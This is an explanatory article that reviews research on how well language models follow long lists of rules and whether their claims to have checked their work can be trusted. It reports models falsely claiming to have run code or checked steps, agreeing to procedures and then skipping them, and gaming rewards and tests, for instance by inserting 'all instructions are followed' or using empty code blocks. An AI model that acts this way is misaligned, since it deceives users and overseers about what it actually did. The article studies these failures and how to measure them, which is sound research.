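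The most likely explanation is that models apply different standards. Qwen3-8B called most of its inferences reasonable, while Kimi K2.5 readily called its own unsupported. A low number of reported problems is therefore a bad reason to choose one model over another. The number can still be informative when comparing texts from the same model. For nine of the twelve models, the judge usually found more problems in the texts where the model itself reported more.

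### One rule at a time or the whole list

A developer can send the checker all forty rules in one prompt, or send forty prompts with one rule each. Separate prompts let the checker focus on one rule at a time, but it has to process the answer forty times.

The results from Su and colleagues favour separate prompts. GPT-4.1 made 130 errors on the 820 answers when it checked each rule in a separate prompt, compared with 177 in the debate and 214 with the optimised prompt, both of which covered the whole list. However, the method with separate prompts also used a logic program to combine the verdicts, which may explain part of the difference. Combining the verdicts is trivial for an ordinary list in which every rule must hold, so the advantage might be smaller there.

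Wen and colleagues also found that judges ranked answers better when they gave a verdict on every rule in a checklist than when they compared whole answers without one. DeepSeek V3.2's agreement with the human ranking was 0.40 with the checklist and 0.29 without it. This supports asking for a verdict on each rule, and a model can also give all the verdicts in response to a single prompt.

Giving each rule its own prompt has a drawback when a model checks its own work. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference when judges received one rule at a time than when they received all the rules together. They suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a model to excuse its own failure. The difference was small, so accuracy probably matters more.

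It is unclear how much a long list of rules worsens a model's checking. Wen and colleagues found that judges ranked several answers less well as the number of rules grew. Su and colleagues measured verdicts on whole answers and saw no clear trend between two and ten rules. Lee, Koh and colleagues measured the stability of verdicts on single rules and found that most judges changed their verdicts most often on instructions with only two rules. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. None of them tested a list of forty rules.

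Separate prompts also don't eliminate false alarms. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of satisfied rules, it raises about 1.9 false alarms on the 40-rule answer whether it checks the rules together or one by one. A repair can also break another rule, so the revised answer needs a check against the whole list, which can raise more false alarms.

Telling a model which rules it broke makes repairs easier. Su and colleagues took nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow and let it revise its answers. When the feedback identified the broken rule and explained the failure, GPT-4.1 corrected all nine answers in fewer than five rounds. When the feedback indicated only that an answer had failed, GPT-4.1 corrected five in fewer than three rounds and one after eleven, but three were still wrong after fifteen. Nine cases are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, but they suggest GPT-4.1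 could repair violations that it had trouble finding.

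## When a model says it checked, did it?

Many self-check lists require the model to end its answer by confirming that it checked the answer against every rule. This confirmation is useful as evidence only if the model is less likely to write it when it hasn't checked.

Suppose a model checks 60% of its answers and always says so afterwards. If it also makes the same claim about 90% of the answers it didn't check, a reader who sees the claim can be 62.5% sure that the check happened, barely more than the 60% they could assume without it. If it made the claim about only 10% of unchecked answers, the reader could be 94% sure. The wording is the same in both cases, so the reader can't tell from one answer how reliable the claim is. To find out, researchers need a record of what the model did that doesn't depend on its own account.

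### What a record can confirm

A model can check its work with a tool, which is a program it can call to open a file, search the web or run code. The software around the model runs each call and records it in a log. The model can claim it opened a file when it didn't, but the claim doesn't add a call to the log.

| Statement | Possible record | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I opened all fifty files" | A log entry for each file | Whether the model used what it read |
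| "I ran the tests and they passed" | The command and its output | Whether the tests cover the change |
| "The email has 38 words" | The email itself | How the model got the number |
| "I checked the tone internally" | Usually none | Whether any comparison took place |

A reasoning trace may contain a written check of the tone, but users seldom see the full trace, and a written check doesn't always affect the answer. Most direct evidence about models' false reports therefore concerns actions that leave a log. Models may make false claims about internal checks more often than about logged actions, because a developer who wants to discourage such claims in training has nothing to compare them with.

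### False reports of actions

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. When challenged, it sometimes invented details, such as the laptop it had supposedly used. People who publish a computed result often mention the program they used, so a model is likely to mention running code when it gives such a result, whether or not it ran any.

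OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, introduced tests for deceptive behaviour. In its launch announcement, the company reported deception in 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses on conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic, compared with 4.8% for o3. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI added tests for two behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, one of which it calls "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The name suggests a weakness of tool logs, which can include calls that did nothing for the task.

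OpenAI also looks for these behaviours by replaying real conversations. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how researchers took users' chats with an earlier model and had the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, respond instead. They found that it sometimes lied to users. It also took or attempted actions users had not asked for, at rates OpenAI describes as low.

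A low rate of deception across all conversations can hide a high rate among claims to have checked. For example, if 5% of answers include such a claim and 1% of all answers include a false one, then one claim in five is false. Someone who relies on self-audits needs to know the rate among claims, which a general deception rate doesn't provide.

### Agreeing to read fifty files

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared what models agreed to do with what their tool logs recorded. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, received 50 files to check. They could open the files one at a time or use a batch tool that processed many at once. The score was the share of files the model opened individually.

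With the default wording, every model scored 0% in all ten of its sessions. Yet in at least 90% of these sessions, the models wrote that they would follow the procedure. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten but used the shortcut every time. Shin calls the difference between the agreement and compliance rates the *compliance gap*.

The meaning of the 0% depends on the instruction, and Shin's paper never gives the full default prompt. The abstract gives the example of an auditor who tells a model to open each file individually, with "no scripts, no agents". Elsewhere, Shin summarises the default wording as "check these files" and the task as "read each file individually". Shin tested an explicit ban on batch reading as a separate condition, so the default prompt probably didn't include one.

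If the prompt said only "check these files", a model could agree and then use the batch tool without breaking its promise. If the prompt asked for each file to be read individually, the models disregarded it in all 60 sessions. The high rate of agreement suggests that the prompt specified a procedure, but the scoring may have counted a general promise to check the files as agreement.

The table shows the average share of files that each model opened individually with the default wording and with three additions to it.

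| Model | Default | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 93% | 70% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 48% | 62% |

With an explicit ban, four of the six models opened at least 90% of the files individually. GPT-4o opened none individually, which is the clearest case of a model not following a procedural instruction, because the ban left no doubt about what the user wanted.

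The deadline column is hard to explain. A deadline is, if anything, a reason to use the faster tool, yet it raised the average to 75%, compared with 66% for the ban. Either these models were sensitive to almost any change in wording, or the prompts differed in a way the short descriptions leave out. In both cases, the 0% is a poor estimate of how often models ignore a clear procedure.

Other experiments in the study show that the models could usually follow the procedure. A single correction partway through the session worked in all 30 cases. When Shin removed the batch tool, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini opened every file individually, which was the only way left to read them. Llama opened 24% of the files.

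In another task, which offered no batch tool, the models had to scan a document for personal data and mask it before analysing the rest. They complied 4% of the time on average, and in most sessions they skipped the masking. This is better evidence that models leave out steps, because they had no convenient tool to use instead of following the procedure.

In contrast, models complied 97% of the time when they had to record a reason for each decision. Shin attributes the difference to training, which rewards detailed and helpful text but not the order of steps. A simpler explanation is that a written reason is part of the output, so a model follows this instruction just by writing one. The score doesn't show whether that reason produced the decision.

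### What the text can reveal

Shin also offers two mathematical results. The first is that a compliance gap is inevitable when training rewards only text. If raters never see the log, a true claim to have read every file earns the same reward as a false one, so training does not favor the true one.

But it gives no reason to prefer the false one either. The proof gets from indifference to a gap only with the additional assumption that models drift towards the behaviour that takes less work, which is plausible for a task with fifty files. The result doesn't cover training in which the developer scores the tool log, as Shin acknowledges.

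The second result is that no reader, human or machine, can detect the gap from text alone. Let *B* be the model's behaviour, such as the share of files it opened individually, and *Y* the text it wrote. The best prediction of the behaviour from the text is the average of *B* among sessions with that text, written E[*B* | *Y*]. Shin defines the *residual* as the difference between the behaviour and this prediction:

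*D* = *B* − E[*B* | *Y*]

According to the theorem, the text carries no information about *D*. Suppose that models that write a detailed report on each file have opened 80% of the files on average, and models that write a one-line confirmation have opened 10%. A reader who knows these averages can learn a lot from the text. The theorem applies only to the variation that the averages don't predict, such as whether a particular session with a detailed report was above or below 80%. It is close to true by definition that the text can't reveal the part of the behaviour it doesn't predict, and the theorem doesn't show that this part is large.

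Its proof also requires the residual to have the same distribution whatever the text is. For a check that either happened or didn't, this assumes nearly everything the theorem is supposed to prove. If *p* is the probability that the check happened, given the text, the residual is 1 − *p* when it did and −*p* when it didn't. These values change with *p*, so the distribution can be the same for every text only if *p* is also the same for every text, which makes the text useless as evidence, or if every text shows with certainty whether the check happened.

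In Shin's experiment, nine people read the text from 29 sessions without seeing the logs. The model had followed the procedure in 15 of these sessions, but a majority of the readers recognised this in none of them. The readers also agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But readers who distrusted every session would also have missed all 15, so missing them doesn't by itself show that the text held no clues.

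Judge models did somewhat better on the same sessions. On average, they chose the right category in 40% to 53% of cases, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three categories. The text therefore contained some evidence about what the model had done, but much less than the log. A program could classify at least 95% of sessions correctly from the log.

### Answers that imply a check

A model can also imply that it has verified something without describing a check. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) studied this with small puzzles. The model saw a table of five candidates and had to decide whether exactly one qualified. One value that could change the answer was marked as not supplied. The instructions defined missing values as unknown, prohibited guessing, and allowed one tool call that would reveal the value. The model could answer that a candidate was "established" or that the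 matter was "not established".

Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, made the call to look up the missing value in 469 of 512 responses. In 33 others (6.4%), it declared a candidate established without doing so. In one of these, it wrote in its reasoning trace that the missing value could change the result, but then treated the value as a "no" and named the candidate.

Bronder's measure doesn't depend on whether the answer was right. In an earlier experiment with 64 puzzles, Qwen made 21 unsupported claims, and 11 of them were correct by luck. A developer who scored only accuracy would have missed more than half of the skipped checks.

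Bronder then continued each of the 33 conversations in three ways. When the tool returned a value that contradicted the claim, Qwen withdrew the claim in all 33 cases. When the value supported the claim, Qwen kept it in all 33. When the tool returned no value, Qwen should have withdrawn the claim because the evidence was still missing, but it never did. The three tool responses differed by a single character, so Qwen must have been responding to the information in them, and the extra turn had no effect by itself.

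This suggests that when a model has skipped a check, giving it the missing evidence helps more than giving it another chance to answer. But the experiment didn't include a message asking Qwen to reconsider, which might have worked better than an empty tool result.

Gemma 4, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, made the tool call in all 512 responses and produced no unsupported claims. It may have detected that evidence was missing, or it may call a tool whenever one is available. Bronder did not test it on complete tables, so the results don't show which explanation is right. The failure is not universal, but it is unknown how common it is in ordinary work, because both sets of puzzles were artificial.

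Qwen's behaviour also varied between attempts. Bronder ran each of 256 puzzles twice. Qwen made an unsupported claim on 31 of them, but on 29 of those it did so in only one of the two runs. A real check in one run therefore doesn't guarantee that the next run of the same prompt will include one.

### Can a model observe its own processing?

A model's statement that it checked a rule internally is reliable only if the model has some access to its own computation. Research at Anthropic gives a reason for doubt. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of computations estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. It apparently described how people explain addition, which it could have learned from its training text.

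A statement that the model compared its draft with each rule could arise in the same way. Careful writers say this about their work, and the model can reproduce the statement without having made the comparison.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether a model's description of its own behaviour is specific to that model. They measured how twelve models behaved in nine sets of tests and asked the models to predict the results. One set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, separately for each academic subject. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would do this 0% of the time in every subject.

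The researchers also asked each model the same questions about capable AI agents in general. Separately, they used what the other models predicted about themselves to predict that model's behaviour. The table gives the correlation between each set of predictions and the model's measured behaviour, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is no relationship.

| Information given | About itself | About AI agents in general | Other models about themselves |
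|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but a model's predictions about itself were no better than its predictions about AI agents in general. The average behaviour of the other models, which can be measured without asking the model anything, predicted its behaviour better than any of these (0.53). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models, when asked about themselves, mostly describe AI assistants in general.

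On tests where a high rate would be harmful, models given only a description did predict lower rates for themselves than for a generic agent, by 15 percentage points. The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably more accurate about themselves than smaller ones, though the uncertainty is wide enough that they could be modestly better.

These results apply most directly to general statements such as "I always verify figures before giving them". They are weaker evidence about a model's report on a single answer, because the model has that answer in its context, perhaps with a trace, and may be able to draw on activations from when it wrote it.

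Other experiments suggest that models have some access of this kind. At Anthropic, Lindsey (2025) inserted the activation pattern for a concept into a running model, then asked whether it noticed anything unusual. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In some cases it reported the inserted pattern before the concept had appeared in its text, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own words. More capable models generally did better.

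Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) found another sign of self-knowledge. They trained models to predict properties of their own responses to new prompts, such as the second character of the response. A model trained this way predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on records of that behaviour did.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest how these findings fit with their own. A model's response to one prompt depends on activations present while it processes that prompt, and training can connect a report to those activations. No single run represents how often the model behaves a certain way across many situations, so the model may have nothing comparable to read.

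A claim to have checked forty rules falls between these cases. It concerns one answer but covers many comparisons that the model would have had to make at different points in the writing. Detecting one strong, artificially inserted concept a fifth of the time falls far short of keeping an accurate record of forty comparisons. None of these experiments tested whether a model can tell that it skipped a rule, so its claim that it skipped none has little support.

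### A checklist with every box ticked

Some prompts ask for a verdict on each rule instead of a single confirmation. The result looks more thorough, but a model that ticks every box without testing anything will still be right about most of the rules. If an answer has an independent 97% chance of satisfying each of forty rules, a fully ticked checklist will be entirely correct for about 30% of answers and wrong about at least one rule for the rest.

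The accuracy of the ticks is therefore a poor test of a checklist. A better test is whether the model leaves a box unticked when the answer breaks the rule. The models in DriftBench failed this test because they never flagged a problem in their checklists.

Asking a model to state its confidence may not help much. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models answer questions about charts and give a confidence from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more confident than Claude Fable 5 but less accurate. It stated an average confidence of 97.8 and answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while Claude Fable 5 stated an average of 89.3 and answered 97.1% correctly.

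Sánchez recommends asking for a *receipt* with each claim, a reference to the specific evidence that supports it. A reader can use the receipt to find that evidence, but not to learn why the model gave its answer. Sánchez doesn't test whether receipts make answers more accurate. He also describes one incident in which a model combined accurate tables of numbers with an invented explanation, so a reader who verifies some parts of a report can't assume that the rest is true.

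On a checklist, the equivalent of a receipt is an entry that depends on the text. For the office manager's email about the budget meeting, the model could replace three of its ticks with these entries:

- Number of words: 38
- Commas: 1, after "figures"
- Courteous tone: "Thank you for being so flexible about the change."

The second entry shows a violation that a tick would have hidden. The third lets the manager judge the tone instead of accepting the model's verdict. If the model wrongly reports 0 commas, the manager can find the mistake by searching the email.

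One of Shin's experiments suggests that specific entries can also change what the model does. When models had to report their findings on each file before moving to the next, they opened 63% of the files individually on average, compared with 0% in the ordinary reading task. Llama stayed at 0%, but the other five models each reached at least 50%. Writing a finding about a file is harder than promising to read it, although a model can also invent a finding.

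A developer can test how reliable a model's checklists are by planting violations. Shin put known errors into the files to test whether the models had read them, and the same method works for rules. The developer takes finished answers, adds a forbidden comma to some, and has the model fill in the checklist for each. If the model ticks "no commas" as often for the altered answers as for the originals, the tick carries no information. If it reports 18 of 20 planted commas and rarely reports one that isn't there, the tick is good evidence about commas, though not about tone or unsupported claims.

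This test measures how well the model checks an answer someone gives it. In normal use, the model fills in the checklist right after writing its own answer, and may do so less carefully. To test this, the developer can collect answers in which code found a violation and count how often the model reported it in the original checklist.

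## What makes a long list of rules work better?

People often recommend having the model print a completed checklist, but this appears to be untested. Kruthof required a checklist from every model in DriftBench, so those results can't show whether it improved the proposals. A checklist at the end of an answer also comes too late to change the text above it. The closest support is Shin's finding that most models opened far more files individually when they had to report on each one before moving on. But that instruction, unlike a row of ticks, made the models do some of the work before they could continue.

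### Changes to the prompt

The simplest remedy is a reminder to follow the rules. In *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM*, Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) added "Make sure to follow all the provided constraints" to requests for Mistral 7B, a small open model. The share of responses that followed every rule rose from 75.2% to 76.8% on 302 requests from real users, but stayed at 60.1% on the IFEval benchmark.

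In MMMT-IF, repeating the rules near the end of a conversation raised the per-rule pass rate of three models from 2024 by an average of 22 points. The only drawback is the extra tokens. Repeating the rules probably helps less when they are already next to the request.

Shortening the list should also help. If a model satisfies each of 40 rules 97% of the time, independently, 30% of its answers will satisfy all of them. With 30 rules, 40% would, and the counting experiments suggest that the per-rule rate would rise as well. But those experiments compared lists that researchers wrote for the purpose. They didn't test what happens when a developer cuts rules from a working list, and some of the deleted rules may have been useful.

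Developers can also tie rules to one part of the answer, for example by replacing "mention the main risks" with "list the main risks in section 3". In tests by Goldstein and colleagues, strong models did better on such rules than on rules about a whole document, but the gain from rewriting an existing rule is uncertain. A word limit for the whole text can't be tied to one section.

A larger output budget helps models that run out of room while reasoning. In Vasileva's experiment, it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's limit from three rules to five, while an instruction to plan first had no effect. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared normal with minimal reasoning on a benchmark of expert-written conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro's all-rules rate was 68.4% with normal reasoning and 60.9% with minimal reasoning, and Claude 4 Sonnet's was 63.8% and 58.2%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was nearly the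 same in both settings. More reasoning uses more tokens and time, so developers should measure the gain on the model they use.

### Decompose, test and revise

The method that Ferraz and colleagues developed, DeCRIM (Decompose, Critique and Refine), is an early example of a more elaborate remedy. One request in their paper is for a Twitter post that makes fun of humanity in a funny and mean tone, promotes AI, has a holiday theme and contains no hashtags. All four models shown included hashtags anyway, one of them "#NoTagNeeded". DeCRIM would handle the request like this:

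1. The model writes a post.
2. The model lists the rules in the request, such as "no hashtags" and "holiday theme".
3. A critic, which can be the same model or another one, tests the post against each rule separately. If the post passes, the user receives it.
4. If it fails, the model receives the request, its post and a description of the failed rules, and writes a new post.
5. The critic tests the new post against every rule, and the cycle repeats for up to ten rounds.

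The table shows the all-rules pass rate for Mistral 7B with different critics. The first row gives the rate for the prompt with the added sentence and no checking.

| Who listed the rules | Critic | Real requests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 76.8% | 60.1% |
| Mistral | Mistral | 75.2% | 60.1% |
| Mistral | Mistral trained as a critic | 80.5% | 60.8% |
| People | Mistral trained as a critic | 82.4% | 64.9% |
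| People | GPT-4 | not tested | 68.2% |
| People | The judge or program that scored the test | 93.7% | 80.4% |

The same model wrote and revised the answers in every row, so it could repair many violations once something else had found them. When the model also listed the rules and criticized its own answers, the procedure did not improve them.

These figures are somewhat optimistic. In the last row, the model revised its answers until the examiner accepted them, so those scores are an upper limit. The researchers also reported scores from whichever number of rounds worked best, which a developer wouldn't know in advance.

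The procedure took 5.6 to 11.2 hours to generate answers to the real requests, compared with 2.5 hours for single answers. It could also make the text worse. When another judge model compared the original and revised IFEval answers for general quality, it chose the original more often. On real requests, it chose the revision at least as often as the original.

DeCRIM also helped a stronger model, GPT-4o. In *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it raised the share of rules GPT-4o followed on IFEval from 78.9% to 86.2%, using an average of almost four turns per answer.

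### Programs for rules that code can test

In 2026, Su and colleagues built a verifier that replaces the critic with code wherever possible. A model first splits the instruction into rules and writes a logical formula for how they relate. For "if the recipient is a customer, include the order number", the formula is true when the recipient isn't a customer or the order number is present. The model then classifies each rule. For a rule about keywords or length, it writes a short Python program, and for a rule about tone or topic, it writes a prompt for a judge.

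The software runs all these checks. If a program crashes, the model has three attempts to repair it before a judge checks that rule instead. A logic solver then combines the verdicts. If the answer fails, the software returns the rules the answer broke, with an explanation, and the writing model can revise and resubmit the answer.

The table compares this method with a single judge prompt on the same 820 answers. The scores are F1, where 100% is perfect.

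| Model | Single judge prompt | Code and judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 95% |
| Qwen3-Max | 72% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67% | 37% |

The method backfired with GPT-4o mini because the model misclassified at least one rule in 508 of the 820 instructions. For a rule about the topic of education, it might write a program that only checked for the word "education". A developer who uses the same list every day can avoid this problem by sorting the rules once by hand, then writing and testing the programs before using them.

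Code has the largest advantage over a judge model on rules that require counting. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a judge model agreed with human annotators on length rules 71% of the time, while a script agreed 100% of the time. On required keywords, the judge model agreed 91% of the time and the script 100%.

It is unclear how many of the rules on a typical list a program can check. Ferraz and colleagues found that only 6.3% of the rules in the real requests they studied matched one of IFEval's 25 code-checkable types. Programs can check many other types too, but the low figure suggests that benchmarks made entirely of code-checkable rules exaggerate how many rules programs can check in practice.

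### Judges for the remaining rules

The remaining rules need a judge, which works better with one rule at a time. Ferraz and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge 982 rules in two ways, writing out its reasoning each time. With all the rules for an answer in one prompt, judging cost $4.10 and the F1 score for finding broken rules was 48.5%. With a separate prompt for each rule, judging cost $8.30 and the score was 65.5%. Two groups of human annotators, at $300 each, scored 75.9% and 66.9%. Sending rules in small groups is a plausible compromise, but this experiment did not test it.

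In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) also found that separate prompts and written reasoning both improved verdicts. They then tested judges on 1,452 hard cases, where four other models had disagreed even when judging the rule by itself. Guessing would score 50% on their measure. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83%, GPT-5.1 72%, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both 56%. The reference answers came from two models and matched human verdicts in 85% of a sample, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference answers.

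Disagreement between judge models can show which verdicts need a second look. On a set of rules that people had labelled, the verdict was right 96.6% of the time when four judge models agreed, but the majority verdict was right only 69.5% of the time when they disagreed. A developer could therefore send the disputed rules to a person, but would have to run four judges to find them.

The judge should not see the writing model's own checklist, which may have misled the judges in DriftBench.

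### Why a repair can break another rule

Different rules often depend on the same words. Suppose a judge finds the office manager's 38-word email too abrupt, and the model adds "We apologise for the short notice." The email is now more courteous, but at 44 words it breaks the 40-word limit. If the model then cuts "The room stays the same", the email has 39 words and passes every check, because no rule requires that sentence, but it leaves out something the staff may need to know.

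Rewriting the whole answer to fix one broken rule can break unrelated rules. If the rewrite has an independent 99% chance of following each of 39 other rules, it has only a 68% chance of following them all. Changing one sentence is safer, but the software still has to test the new version against the full list.

Zhao and colleagues attribute some of DeCRIM's failures to this problem and try to prevent it before the model writes. They generate eleven trial answers to estimate how satisfying one rule changes the chance of satisfying another. When two rules interfere, a model writes an extra instruction, which they call a *bridge constraint*, to reconcile them. If an explanation must be comprehensive but stay within 200 words, the bridge constraint might be to use short sections with bullet points for the key details.

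The paper reports a per-rule rate of 88.7% for GPT-4o on IFEval, 2.5 points above DeCRIM, with 1.15 turns per answer instead of 3.85. It also reports that the first turn uses 37% more tokens, which seems too low for eleven trial answers. Its task completion rate of 89.6% is higher than its per-rule rate, which the paper's own definition rules out when every rule simply passes or fails, as IFEval's do. Telling the model how to reconcile two demands is sensible, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

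### Sorting a forty-rule list

Suppose a company has 40 style rules for its emails to customers. The developer could sort them like this:

| Treatment | Rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 22 | At most 300 words; no exclamation marks; no words from a banned list; the standard contact line at the end |
| Separate judge | 10 | The first sentence answers the customer's question; every promise matches the refund policy |
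| Guidance for writing only | 8 | Sound warm; prefer concrete words; keep the email easy to follow |

*Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes the training of an open model, divides its checks in a similar way. Programs check paragraph counts, capital letters and forbidden words, and a judge checks matters such as whether the answer respects a preference from several turns earlier. The developers left out qualities that were desirable but not required, because scoring them added noise and pushed the model towards longer answers. Warmth and concreteness are qualities of this kind. The model can still aim for them as it writes the email, but a pass or fail verdict on them would often be arbitrary.

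Software can apply some of the 22 rules without the model. For example, it can add the contact line, and the developer can then delete that rule from the prompt.

We assume the model satisfies each rule 97% of the time, independently of the others. The programs find every violation of the rules they check, and the judge finds 60% of the violations of the rules it checks, roughly the rate estimated earlier for Gemini 3 Pro. The model repairs 95% of the violations reported to it without breaking any other rule. The table gives the share of emails that satisfy all the rules in each group, and the share that satisfy all 40.

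| Stage | 22 code rules | 10 judged rules | 8 guidance rules | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 51% | 74% | 78% | 30% |
| After the programs | 97% | 74% | 78% | 56% |
| After the programs and the judge | 97% | 88% | 78% | 67% |

The programs account for most of the improvement and take almost no compute to run. The judge takes ten calls per email and sometimes flags rules that the email satisfies. If it wrongly flags 5% of satisfied rules, it raises an average of about one false alarm for every two emails, and around three quarters of all emails need at least one revision. If one needless edit in ten breaks a rule, the final figure falls from 67% to about 63%.

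The guidance rules now account for much of the remaining failure. If the developer stopped counting them, the rate would rise to 85% without any change to the emails.

A model that satisfied each rule 99% of the time, instead of 97%, would satisfy all 40 rules in 67% of its first drafts (0.99^40), before any checking. Vasileva similarly concludes that the main way to raise the limit is to make models more reliable on each rule. The companies that train the models can change that reliability, but most developers who write prompts can't.

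### Training models to follow rules

In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes many answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When code can check whether an answer follows a rule, the result of that check can serve as the score.

Pyatkin and colleagues used this method in 2025 on Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. The standard version scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench, whose rule types are unfamiliar to models. The version trained on rules scored 92.2% on IFEval and about 45% on IFBench. Training on prompts with up to five or six rules worked better than training on prompts with fewer rules, although neither test has more than three rules per prompt.

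Much of what models learn is still specific to the rules they practise. Even on familiar rule types, Tülu did worse when the test used numbers outside the training range, such as limits below 20 sentences when it had practised with limits of 20 to 40. An unusual rule is therefore likely to fail more often than a common one.

Training on programmatic checks can also teach a model to pass the checks without doing what the user asked. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the user asks what discount would maximise a flower shop's profit and adds rules about keywords, length and highlighted text. The trained model keeps repeating the keywords in bold and never solves the problem. Tülu's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after this training.

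Adding a general quality score to the reward brought AlpacaEval back up to 31.6. But IFBench then reached only 30%, compared with 25.5% before training, so most of the gain on unfamiliar rules was lost. The two training runs also differed in other settings, which may explain part of the difference.

Goldstein and colleagues found the same problem when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the training rules that Pyatkin and colleagues published. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390, while the reward reached its maximum. They then trained the model on their own set, LIFT-Train, in which most of the reward depends on whether each section contains what the user asked for. The model didn't show the same tendency to exploit the reward. The table shows its scores after 180 steps.

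| Test | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Goldstein and colleagues' own test | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

Each training set mainly improved results on tests similar to it. LIFT-Train raised the other four scores by about a point or less, which could be chance. Rewarding content prevented the answers from collapsing, but it didn't give this small model a general ability to follow rules.

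Results with expert-written checklists are more encouraging. He and colleagues trained one model to write checklists for new prompts and another to judge answers against them, then used the verdicts to train Llama 4 Maverick. Its all-rules rate on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, and its score on MultiChallenge, a separate test with long conversations, rose from 37.4% to 40.3%. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) also reports substantial gains that carried over to other tests, from training on 1,000 prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each, about the length of many self-check lists.

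He and colleagues got their best average score, 58.1%, by rewarding only answers that satisfied every criterion. Partial credit averaged 53.6%, although it did better on rules carried over from earlier turns. The all-or-nothing reward may not suit long lists. A model that satisfies each of 40 rules 80% of the time would satisfy all of them in about one in 7,500 answers, so it would almost never receive a reward to learn from.

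In the project's early experiments, Llama also learned to add statements such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which led the judge to give undeserved high scores. He and colleagues reduced the problem by training a better judge and adding two criteria to every checklist, one against self-evaluation in the answer and one against cutting the answer off before the end. A model trained with a weaker judge could learn to say it has checked its answer instead of checking it.

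Finished models also take shortcuts. In Vasileva's test, 51% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's passes on one formatting rule, and all of GPT-5.2's, came from empty code blocks. Another rule required the sentences' word counts to read the same forwards and backwards. Llama 3.1 405B often met it by repeating its sentences in reverse order. The test can't show whether the models learned these tricks in training. The same tricks work on a developer's own checking programs, since a check for three headings will pass a report with no text under them. Each rule about form therefore needs a companion rule about content, which will usually need a judge.
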